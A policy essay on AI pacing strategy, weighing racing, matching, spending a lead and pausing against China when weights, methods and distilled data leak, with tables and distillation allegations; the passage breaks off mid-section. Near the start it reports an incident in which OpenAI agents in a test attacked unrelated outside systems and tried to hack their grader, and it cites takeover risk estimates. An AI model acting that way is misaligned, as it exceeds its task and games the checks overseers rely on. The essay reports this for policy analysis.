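# Matching China's pace or pausing: AI strategy when models and algorithms leak

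## Racing, matching, spending a lead and pausing

A slowdown in artificial intelligence (AI) is a deliberate choice to improve AI models more slowly than money, chips and talent would allow. The country or company with the most capable models (the leader) may worry that if it slows down, its strongest competitor (the rival) may keep going. In 2026 the leader is the United States, home of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rival is China. But if the leader guards its work badly, much of what it builds reaches the rival, so speeding up helps the rival too, and slowing down may hold the rival back.

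An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its tasks well. For a leading model, this takes months and a great deal of money, but copying the file is quick and cheap. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers give the file away, which is called releasing open weights.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods used to produce a model's weights, including how to prepare the data, how to arrange the network, and which training recipes work and which waste time. A better method produces a better model with the same computing power, or an equally good model with less. Some of this knowledge is recorded in documents and code. The rest is unwritten knowledge that engineers can pass on when they talk to others or change jobs.

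Distillation lets a developer copy part of the ability of someone else's stronger model without stealing any files. The developer asks that model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

Computing power, or compute, means the chips that developers divide between training new models, running experiments and answering customers' requests (inference). A rival can't copy chips like files, so it has to make, buy or smuggle its own. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, listed chips alongside weights, algorithms and tacit training knowledge as things China may want to steal, both to lift its own industry and to undercut American markets and influence. Lohn also cautioned that China appears to be running a different race. Regardless of cost, American companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that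 could replace much of the workforce and improve itself.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), is the fullest recent argument from inside the industry for a leading developer to slow down. It gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to do a growing share of the work of building the next AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement, and since about the summer of 2026 progress had sped up so much that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test, attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over much of the internet.

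Amodei saw little value in the 2023 calls for a pause because there was nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to show the faults that matter, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do show such faults, so in his view an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

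No one knows how much the pace of AI development affects the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, gives illustrative figures. In its example, AI goes from fully automating coding to beating top human experts at nearly everything in a year and a half. The chance of takeover is 75% at full speed and around 40% under strict risk limits that still keep the United States ahead of China. The group stresses that it is very unsure how fast AI will progress and how hard alignment will be. A reader who puts the full-speed risk at 2% will see much less reason to slow down, and the discussion of China that follows won't change that.

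### The four policies

Racing means advancing as fast as possible.

Matching means advancing only as fast as needed to avoid being overtaken. The leader decides on the smallest lead it will tolerate, watches the rival, and sets its pace to keep that lead.

Spending the lead means first building an advantage, then slowing down or stopping to work on safety until the rival has nearly caught up. People in the field usually call this "burning the lead".

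Pausing means stopping the advance of capabilities, whatever the rival does.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead, meaning that the rival's best model today is as good as the leader's best model of six months ago. If a step is one month of the leader's full-speed progress, the leader is at step 6 and the rival is at step 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the rival advances half a step a month whatever the leader does, and that a leader that matches the rival's pace wants to keep its entire current lead.

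| Policy | Each of months 1 to 6 | Each of months 7 to 12 | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | One step forward | One step forward | Leader at 18, rival at 6 |
| Matching | Half a step forward, because that is the rival's speed | Half a step forward, or more or less if the rival's speed has changed | Leader at 12, rival at 6 |
| Spending the lead | One step forward, so that the lead grows from six steps to nine | No step; staff and chips go to safety work while the lead shrinks from nine steps to six | Leader at 12, rival at 6 |
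| Pausing | No step | No step, although the rival draws level in month 12 | Leader at 6, rival at 6 |

A leader that matches and one that spends its lead finish the year in the same place, but they pass the time at different levels. The matching leader has two months at every level, where a racing leader has one. The leader that spends its lead moves through those levels quickly and then has six months at the top, helped by the best models it can build. Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* that the whole reason to slow down as late as possible is that alignment research goes better with AIs on the brink of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) than with weaker ones. In Alexander's example, a careful company, or several acting together, has only its lead of six months or two over the nearest careless company, and can use that time well or badly.

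AI Futures Project agrees that time late in AI development is more valuable than time early on, because the AIs become more dangerous and more useful towards the end. But it notes that if protection against theft and distillation is weak, time at lower capability levels may be more valuable, because there is less for a competitor to steal or distil.

The policies diverge after month 12. The matching leader can continue at half speed for as long as the rival does. The leader that is spending its lead can stand still for at most another twelve months while the rival advances half a step a month, and then it must move again or accept second place. The pausing leader stays where it is and lets the rival pass. Alexander's essay attacks this last position, which it labels SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), arguing that its supporters have no plan for the case in which everybody else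 keeps racing.

Matching is a rule for setting a speed, which can be anywhere from zero to full speed. A leader that insisted on keeping its six-step lead would have to race if its rival could manage a full step a month on its own, but could stop if the rival stopped. The speed also depends on how large a lead the leader wants to keep. A leader content to be three steps ahead at the end of the year, instead of six, would need to take only three steps in twelve months, a quarter of full speed.

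The table does not account for leaks, which change nearly every row. If the leader's new work reaches the rival within months, a leader that races does not end the year twelve steps ahead, because its work speeds up the rival too. A leader that hopes to spend a lead of nine may find that six months of racing added nothing to its initial lead of six. Under matching, the rival's speed, which the leader is trying to match, depends partly on the leader's own speed. During a pause, the rival can still copy everything the leader has already built.

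Pacing, a term used throughout the 2026 debate, covers every speed above zero and below the maximum, so it is not a separate fifth policy. A leader that matches its rival is pacing whenever the rival is slow enough for the leader to go below full speed. A leader that spends its lead is also pacing if it slows down without stopping completely. A country could also pace without regard to any rival, for instance by permanently holding companies to half their present speed. Usage varies in borderline cases. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. The proposals from AI Futures Project define it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level arrive in a given country, and they count a temporary full stop as the simplest option.

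The other options on that menu suggest how a government could set a speed in practice. It could require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. It could forbid them to use any model in AI research until nine months after the model finished training. Or it could cap the risk each company runs, as estimated by outside assessors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggested a milder measure in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies now spend perhaps half of their compute on research and training. Kokotajlo guessed offhand that capping this share at 20% would slow progress by a quarter or a half, and progress at half the present speed would still be among the fastest technological changes in history.

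### Plans A to D

Strategists who worry about AI takeover have their own labels for these choices. The letters have been fairly stable, their contents less so.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will they need and how much time they give for safety work. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and gives about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, almost nobody in charge cares, and a small team inside a company does what it can with a little compute.

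In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh described the politics of Plans A to D. Plan A is an agreement, chiefly between the United States and China, to slow down, with ways for each side to check that the other is not secretly training beyond the limit. In Plan B, the US government is committed but there is no strong agreement. The government builds a lead of at least a year, brings willing AI projects together, sabotages unwilling ones, including Chinese projects, and then spends the lead on alignment research done by AIs. Plan C is a race between companies in which the leader has some concern about alignment and gathers compute and power to gain time for alignment work later. In Plan D, companies also race, but the leader is not concerned about alignment.

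Marsh ranks the plans from best to worst in alphabetical order, and thinks takeover by AI or by a small group of people is roughly half as likely under Plan A as under Plan B. The main argument against Plan B is that nobody can predict how such a race would end. The United States could build a decisive advantage and impose its will on everyone else. It could hand control to AIs it does not fully trust to gain that advantage sooner. China could anticipate either outcome and escalate, possibly to war. Or the two countries could make a deal years later, with many more chips to account for and less trust. Marsh nevertheless thought Plans C and D were the most likely to happen, and Plan A the least.

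By July 2026 the meanings of the plan letters had changed slightly. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a long scenario that its six authors offer as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo described the alternatives for 80,000 Hours. Plan D now stands for "do nothing" or "default". Plan C uses up the US lead on regulation, but only as much as the country can adopt while still beating China, which allows a delay of a few months at most. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese projects to Plan C. A new Plan S shuts everything down. In the scenario's short sketches of Plans B, C and D, negotiations fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. *AI 2040* puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total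 catastrophe even if it does.

Plan D is racing, and Plans B and C spend a lead. Plan A is pacing by agreement. Plan S is pausing by agreement, which differs from pausing regardless of what the rival does.

Matching is not one of the lettered plans, but it is closest to Plan C as Kokotajlo describes it, since both set the amount of caution by what the competition with China allows. Plan C, however, takes China's speed as given and treats the lead as a fixed number of months that can be used only once. Under matching, the leader keeps measuring China's speed and allows for the possibility that China will slow down when there is less to copy. Matching also needs less from the government than Plan B, because it involves no sabotage, and less from China than Plan A, because it involves no deal.

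The AI Futures Project proposals for American regulation come closest to a worked-out matching policy. Washington would set the tolerable level of risk at whatever the United States could achieve alone. The United States could tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones and relax them if China accelerated. If Chinese dominance became imminent, American companies would speed up again. The proposals also include an estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely, which gives the United States room to adjust its pace.

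These proposals amount to a domestic-first version of Plan A. In *AI 2040*, the deal with China comes before any serious regulation at home. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Richard Ngo, a critic of the scenario, had a point in calling this order backwards, because it concedes from the start that America cannot regulate AI unless others do the same, when large parts of the American public want regulation regardless. Kokotajlo now leans towards regulating at home first, then looking at what China does, and seeking a deal if China races ahead recklessly. A country that begins by matching could therefore arrive at Plan A, but it could also never get a deal, in which case matching would have to work by itself.

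### Good coordination, weak security

Whether any of this can work depends on whether the leader's companies and government can agree on a common pace and keep to it. It also depends on their security, meaning how well they protect weights, methods and access to their models.

| | Strong security | Weak security |
|---|---|---|
| **Good domestic coordination** | The leader can choose its pace, and the rival must advance mostly by its own efforts. The lead is a real reserve of time. | The leader can choose its pace, but much of what it builds reaches the rival. A faster pace buys less lead, and a slower one may cost less. |
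| **Bad domestic coordination** | The companies race one another. The rival abroad is far behind and hardly affects the pace. | The companies race one another and the rival follows close behind on what leaks. |

There is little to decide in the bottom row, because nobody can carry out a decision. A company that slows down alone mostly just loses customers to its competitors. The top left cell is easier to reason about than the rest, because the leader knows roughly how many months of lead it has and the argument is about when to spend them.

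The top right cell is the hard one, because the leader has a real choice but the usual argument for racing no longer works. That argument is that a big lead now will improve safety later, but a rival that can take the weights can erase a year's lead in the time it takes to copy a file. AI Futures Project points out that, with security as poor as it is, a race to superhuman AI could end with China getting those abilities right after the American companies do. It adds that slowing capabilities while rapidly improving security might leave the United States further ahead when the lead matters most. Kokotajlo went further, telling 80,000 Hours that so much Chinese progress comes from American progress that the most effective way for America to slow China may be to slow itself. He called these thoughts tentative.

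The same leaks can also be a reason to hurry, however. If the leader pauses, its rival can keep learning from the leader's existing models and methods, and the leader may be unable to tell how much the rival has learned. Within a year, a rival that had only been copying might learn enough to advance on its own. A country that cannot keep its best model out of foreign hands will also worry about what its rivals are building. Coordination does not resolve these concerns, because it lets the leader act on a decision about pace but does not help it make that decision.

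### How close the United States is to that position

The part of the description about weak security fits the United States now. AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against nation-state spies, and Kokotajlo assumes Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all of them, though he admits there is little public information to go on.

Coordination is further off, but much closer than it was at the start of 2026. In July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI works on improving AI. The letter had over 1,000 signatures within about a week, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, later put the number at over 1,300. The employees asked only for the ability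 to slow down together with other countries, so people who oppose any slowdown today could sign in good conscience. The letter is limited evidence of coordination, because employees do not set their companies' pace.

In September a chief executive, Amodei, joined the debate. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes a plan with three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access of the kind its own employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help judge whether its models and its training methods are sound. The model is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once, whatever other companies did.
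- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Domestic coordination, as used here, is the middle step. Amodei concedes that some of its most useful forms are legally difficult and need the government's support, since antitrust law is normally meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. The evaluators matter because a company is unlikely to keep to a limit if it cannot tell whether the others are doing so. Amodei also claims that coordinated pacing would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor the American lead. The claim about commercial advantage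 is fairly safe among American companies, since they would all slow down together. Whether the United States would keep its lead over China depends on how fast China can advance without the American companies.

Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that two of Amodei's main competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, had echoed the call. Echoing it does not commit either of them to act on it. OpenAI argues in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, and that the choice belongs to democratic processes. This position leaves the decision to the federal government, and could mean either that OpenAI would accept a legal limit or that it will not slow down until there is one.

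Washington's first answers were cool, and they were about China. According to Reuters reports that Qi relays, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in mid-September that a moratorium on AI development would lose America its competitive edge to China, and that the companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted AI labs held accountable for what they make but thought it important to stay ahead of China. (The Chinese experts in the article saw no real conflict between the two American camps, and read both as attempts to contain China.)

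By November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry, and the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The essay also outlined a possible law with five principles. The first three would require developers to assess their models' risks, put the models through tests and audits, and let embedded evaluators in. The fourth is a speed limit that stops recursive self-improvement from running to its full extent, and the fifth is pacing. The last two would make domestic coordination a legal duty. All five are one chief executive's proposals, though, and Anthropic's voluntary steps towards them bind only Anthropic.

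There is some reason to think the government could move quickly. AI Futures Project believes it could already require companies to pace, with essentially no preparation, although the group's members disagree on whether aggressive pacing should start now or wait until AI can fully automate coding. Kokotajlo's example to 80,000 Hours was the Trump administration, which had treated licensing AI models as an abomination. It later used an export control order to stop the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models because it feared that users could get round the model's safeguards. A government that can halt one model at short notice has at least some of the means to set a common pace. It is less clear whether it would use that power evenly or keep to the pace it had set.

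The two sides in Washington are also closer than their slogans suggest. Johnson objected to a moratorium, which is a pause, and Amodei rejects pausing too. The November essay calls it both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A matching policy fails by definition if it doesn't meet Bessent's condition of staying ahead of China. The two sides disagree about whether America can slow down without stopping and still stay ahead, which is a factual question about China.

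*America First*, a Substack essay written soon after the Pacing the Frontier letter, notes that Americans debating the letter tend to say both that China will overtake if America slows down and that Chinese models are good because Chinese companies copy American ones. If copying accounts for most of China's progress, the United States could slow the whole field down by itself, without a treaty. If it accounts for little, Johnson is right to worry. The author leaned towards the first view, citing signs that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had borrowed something from American models, but granted that Chinese teams are very talented and have invented techniques that American labs now use. The author called the argument speculation and asked what share of any new foreign model's abilities comes from American models already on the market, a figure nobody had.

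## How models and methods pass between rivals

One reason nobody has that figure is that American work reaches Chinese developers by several routes, each providing something different. Stolen weights give them a finished model, stolen methods help them build better models, and distillation produces training data. A developer that publishes its work may give away all of these at once. For a leader choosing its pace, it matters how long each kind of help lasts and whether it gives the rival a one-time gain or speeds up its progress from then on.

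### Stolen weights

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) called the models themselves the crown jewels of AI companies. Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. The weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, so stealing them is hard but possible. A thief who succeeds gets all the original model's capabilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. The thief can also alter the model and build on it.

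To use the file, the thief needs chips and some engineers, but no training data. In ChinaTalk's July 2026 podcast *Kimi and Xi*, the staff writer Aqib Zakaria relayed an estimate that running Moonshot's Kimi K3, a very large model, takes about a dozen chips and a couple of million dollars. That is within reach of almost any government or large company. But serving a whole country's businesses, or running many thousands of copies at once, takes large data centres, so the stolen file is worth much more to a rival with plenty of chips.

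Lohn told the US-China commission that China's motives for stealing AI were limited until recently but had begun to grow. The best models now give an advantage in hacking, and Anthropic has kept the strongest of these, Claude Mythos Preview, off the open market. A foreign government that cannot buy access to Mythos has to steal it to find out what it can do. Anthropic also holds a backlog of thousands of unrepaired software flaws found by its models, which would be worth stealing even without the model.

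Toner's list of known thefts from AI companies includes no model weights. This is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any, because spies who had copied them would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Stolen methods

Toner noted that an algorithmic secret is often just a few sentences, perhaps only one, which an intruder could steal from an internal document or a company chat. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded machines, but its researchers take what they know with them when they leave for another employer or country.

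China has worked hard to attract these people. Lohn described its use of both rewards, such as the Thousand Talents Program, which recruits experts from abroad, and coercion through Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to bring people back to China. American policies that discouraged foreign researchers also helped China attract them.

A rival that obtains a method may still lack the experience to use it. Lohn drew a comparison with the machines that print the most advanced chips. They are hard to build even from stolen designs, and harder to keep running, because the necessary experience is spread across teams of engineers. AI may be weakening this protection, because companies are writing down how they work so that AI agents can do more of it, and hackers can copy written knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads.

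Confirmed thefts vary in kind. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, of taking large amounts of confidential material from Google in 2022 and 2023. This was the first AI-related conviction under the Economic Espionage Act. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers.

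Toner, who listed all three thefts, did not attribute those at OpenAI or Mercor to China. Much of what Ding took concerned the design of Google's AI chips, which is of limited use without access to the most advanced chip factories. Nearly all of those factories belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. The public record shows that outsiders can get at the secrets of leading companies, but it contains no confirmed case of a Chinese developer using a stolen method to build a better model.

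### What each theft is worth over time

In the earlier example, a racing leader is at step 6, and a rival at step 0 advances half a step a month by itself. To see how stealing a model differs from stealing a method, suppose the rival steals either the leader's best weights at the start or a set of methods that raises its own speed to three quarters of a step a month. All of these numbers are made up for illustration.

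| Month | Leader | Rival without theft | Rival with stolen weights | Rival with stolen methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 14 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 18 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 24 | 30 | 12 | 12 | 18 |

The rival that steals the weights catches up on the day of the theft, then falls behind again because the stolen model does not improve. By month 12 its own models are as good as the stolen one, and from then on it is where it would have been without the theft. The rival that steals the methods gains nothing on the first day, but it overtakes the first rival after month 8. After two years it is six steps ahead of where it would have been without the theft.

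How fast a stolen model goes out of date depends on how fast the leader advances. If the leader in the table paused at step 6, a rival with the stolen weights would match it from the first day. A rival with only the stolen methods would take eight months to catch up, and a rival with neither would take twelve. A leader that plans to pause therefore loses the most if its weights are stolen just before the pause.

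The table overstates the value of methods in one respect. A single trick gives a fixed improvement that every later model inherits, until something better replaces it or the rival would have discovered it anyway. To sustain three quarters of a step a month, the rival needs either a steady supply of new tricks or a lasting improvement in how it does research. The table also understates the value of weights, because a thief can study how the stolen model is built, train it further, and use it without limit to produce training data for its own models.

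Chips limit what a method can do. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of roughly five to one. Suppose the leader discovers a method that halves the computing power needed for a given result. While only the leader has it, its effective advantage is more than ten to one. If the rival steals the method, the ratio returns to about five to one, because the theft doesn't give the rival any more chips.

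### When the stolen model can do research

A model that can do AI research blurs this distinction. A rival that steals one gets both a finished product and a way to find new methods. In the table, the rival might start building from step 6 and also advance at three quarters of a step a month. After a year it would be at step 15, three steps behind the leader instead of twelve.

Chips also limit this, because the rival has to divide them between running copies of the stolen AI researcher and running the experiments those copies propose. Meanwhile, the leader moves on to better AI researchers and may speed up too. But the rival can still become faster than it was without having the best AI researcher.

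Rivals can already rent some of this help instead of stealing it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of its Claude models, staff at the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude to build internal systems for developing models, create training exercises and study new model designs. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used Claude to launch and supervise training runs. Chinese models have started to do such work too. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites a claim by the Chinese developer MiniMax that M2.7 was its first model to assist in its own training.

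A rival can speed up its research by paying to use the leader's models, much as it can by stealing a method. The leader can end paid access by closing the account, but it can't take back a stolen file.

### What distillation gives

A developer trains a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, it imitates very good solutions and then practises on hard problems, with a reward each time it succeeds. CNAS identified four uses for a stronger American model during this training.

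The most familiar way to learn from a stronger model is synthetic data, meaning tasks and answers that one model writes to train another. A developer can also collect the stronger model's chain of thought, its step-by-step working, because a model learns more from this than from the final answer. The stronger model can also clean the developer's existing data by removing duplicates, junk and subtle mistakes, or grade the weaker model's answers during practice. Almost any program can check a sum, but only a very capable model can judge whether someone has translated a large piece of software into another programming language without breaking it.

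These gains build on one another, because a model that has imitated better solutions can solve more practice problems and so learns more from practising. Anthropic also found that a distilled model improves in areas the copied conversations hardly cover, including biology and hacking, because it learns general reasoning. The distilled model does not inherit the original model's safeguards against dangerous requests.

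Distillation can't produce a complete copy of a model. Toner said it lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of its own training. The rival still needs a good base model, a working training process and engineers who can run it. It needs fewer chips because American data centres generate the teacher model's answers, but it still needs some to train on those answers and to serve the finished model.

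The benefit of distillation also varies greatly between tasks. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a developer without its own training process for a skill can gain massively from a little data produced by the best model at it. Most distillation, in Lambert's view, is duller work such as refining data the developer already has. Florian Brand, an engineer at the American company Prime Intellect, went further in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, calling worries about distillation largely overblown and saying it is only a small part of the training process.

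Imitation can bring a student model closer to its teacher's ability but not past it. Practice on hard problems can take the student further, but the rival has to do that work itself. To keep benefiting from distillation, the rival needs access to each better model the leader builds. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that MiniMax was distilling one Claude model when Anthropic released a better one, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Distillation therefore keeps raising the rival's level as long as the leader keeps selling better models. If the leader stops, the rival can finish learning from the last model, but then it has no better answers to copy.

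Some products of distillation, such as good practice problems and cleaned data, remain useful for later models even after a developer stops using the teacher model. CNAS also pointed out that once one Chinese developer has gained an ability this way and released its model, other Chinese developers can distil from that model freely.

### The distillation record

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running distillation campaigns against Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 13 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The companies mainly targeted Claude's skill at coding, using other software and working through long tasks by itself.

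CNAS quoted an estimate by Lambert that these 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. For comparison, Epoch AI, a research group, put the set of example solutions used to train DeepSeek's R1 model at 6.4 billion tokens. The companies' shares of the exchanges were very unequal. DeepSeek made under 1% of them, and if its exchanges were of average length, it collected fewer tokens than it had used for R1. An even split would have given each company about eight to twenty times the R1 figure.

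In a June letter to American lawmakers, which Lawfare summarised, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of 28.8 million further exchanges between April 22 and June 5. The September report named seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What it took, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning transcripts for three versions of its Qwen models |
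| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning transcripts, and answers that Claude gave to Moonshot's own customers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning transcripts, and answers that Claude gave to DeepSeek's own customers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning transcripts, grading and data cleaning |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | New versions of its users' coding sessions, and grading |

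The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to intensity. DeepSeek made over three times as many exchanges per day as Moonshot, and Alibaba made about twice as many as DeepSeek. Alibaba's total is more than nine times the total for all three companies in February. Better detection may explain part of that rise.

The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic said SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so an American company that counts the requests Chinese developers send it will miss some of the material they learn from.

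These are detailed allegations. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to named companies with high confidence, based on its own account records, which outsiders cannot inspect. It also competes with the companies it accuses and has campaigned for the chip export controls that hurt them. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns against their models, and on September 8 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the agencies said the companies had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It is reasonable to believe that distillation took place on a very large scale.

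The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February allegations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported that Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from Global Times. It also quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used way to compress models and accused Anthropic of trying to kick away the ladder.

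The Chinese government has replied more forcefully. In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build K3, the Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. It also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, as CSET notes in introducing its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September a ministry spokesperson called the joint advisory groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry is right that distillation is common, and American developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

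It is unclear whether this is legally theft. Toner described it as a breach of the American companies' terms of service. Lohn reviewed the federal laws on computer fraud, copyright and economic espionage and could not say with certainty that any prohibits it.

The case of Kimi K3 is less settled than the record as a whole. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no good evidence for the US accusation, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Anthropic's count of 23 million exchanges covers the weeks before K3 came out. But Anthropic did not name K3 in its account of Moonshot, although it did name the versions of Qwen that it believes Alibaba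 trained on Claude's reasoning. Moonshot may therefore have collected a great deal from Claude without that material contributing much to K3's quality.

Not every Chinese developer distilled its competitors' models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026). If so, at least one well-informed person in the Chinese industry thought distillation made progress noticeably faster.

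Volume is a poor measure of benefit. CyberScoop reported that the three American agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but Toner thought it unlikely to be even the main reason they keep up.

All the distillation campaigns in Anthropic's September report targeted models on general sale. Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected users. A leader can therefore prevent distillation of its best model by not selling it. Anthropic has since reported that new safeguards cut what distillers can extract from the models it does sell by 90 to 99%.

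Withholding a model does not keep its abilities exclusive for long. By the end of September, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, a new model from Zhipu, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had tried before the release to copy the hacking skills of a model from another American company. That attempt may explain part of GLM-5.3's ability, but Zhipu evidently did not need access to Mythos to come close to it.

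### Publication, and leaks in the other direction

Publication gives a competitor the same things as theft, legally and for free. The competitor can learn methods from a technical report that explains how a developer trained a model, and it can download the model itself if the weights are open. It still needs chips and engineers, but it can study the material openly from the day of release.

Most of the models and methods that pass between rivals now come from China. Lohn noted that American companies used to lead in both closed and open models but have lost the lead in open ones. Two Chinese releases drew particular attention in the summer of 2026. Zakaria told ChinaTalk that American AI circles had believed the United States was pulling further ahead until Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 showed that this was wrong.

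Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, with the weights due on July 27. With 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters, it is one of the largest open-weight models so far, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites and apps. In Moonshot's own benchmarks, reported in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, K3 generally beat two American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and lost to a third, Claude Fable 5.

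American companies already build on Chinese models. MarketWatch reports that Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, based its Composer 2 model on an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, and that Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, used K2.5's outputs in the final training of its Inkling model. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that Beijing made its own complaint in July, accusing American companies of training on Chinese models.

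A country that is ahead gains little from a weaker model's weights apart from lower costs, but it can gain more from the methods behind that model. With five times the chips, American developers could get more out of a good Chinese idea than the Chinese developers who published it.

Chinese weights would become more valuable to the United States if it slowed down and China caught up. Suppose the leader in the example pauses at step 6 and the rival passes it in month 13. If the rival publishes its best model, the leader can run the same model within days, so it loses much less by being overtaken than if the rival had kept the model secret. How much the United States would lose by going too slowly therefore depends partly on whether China keeps publishing its best models.

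### Whether China will keep publishing

A few days after the K3 launch, China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke strongly in favour of open source at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in his most substantial speech on AI so far. The ChinaTalk writer Irene Zhang found the speech consistent with Chinese policy documents since about 2022, which stress openness and inclusiveness.

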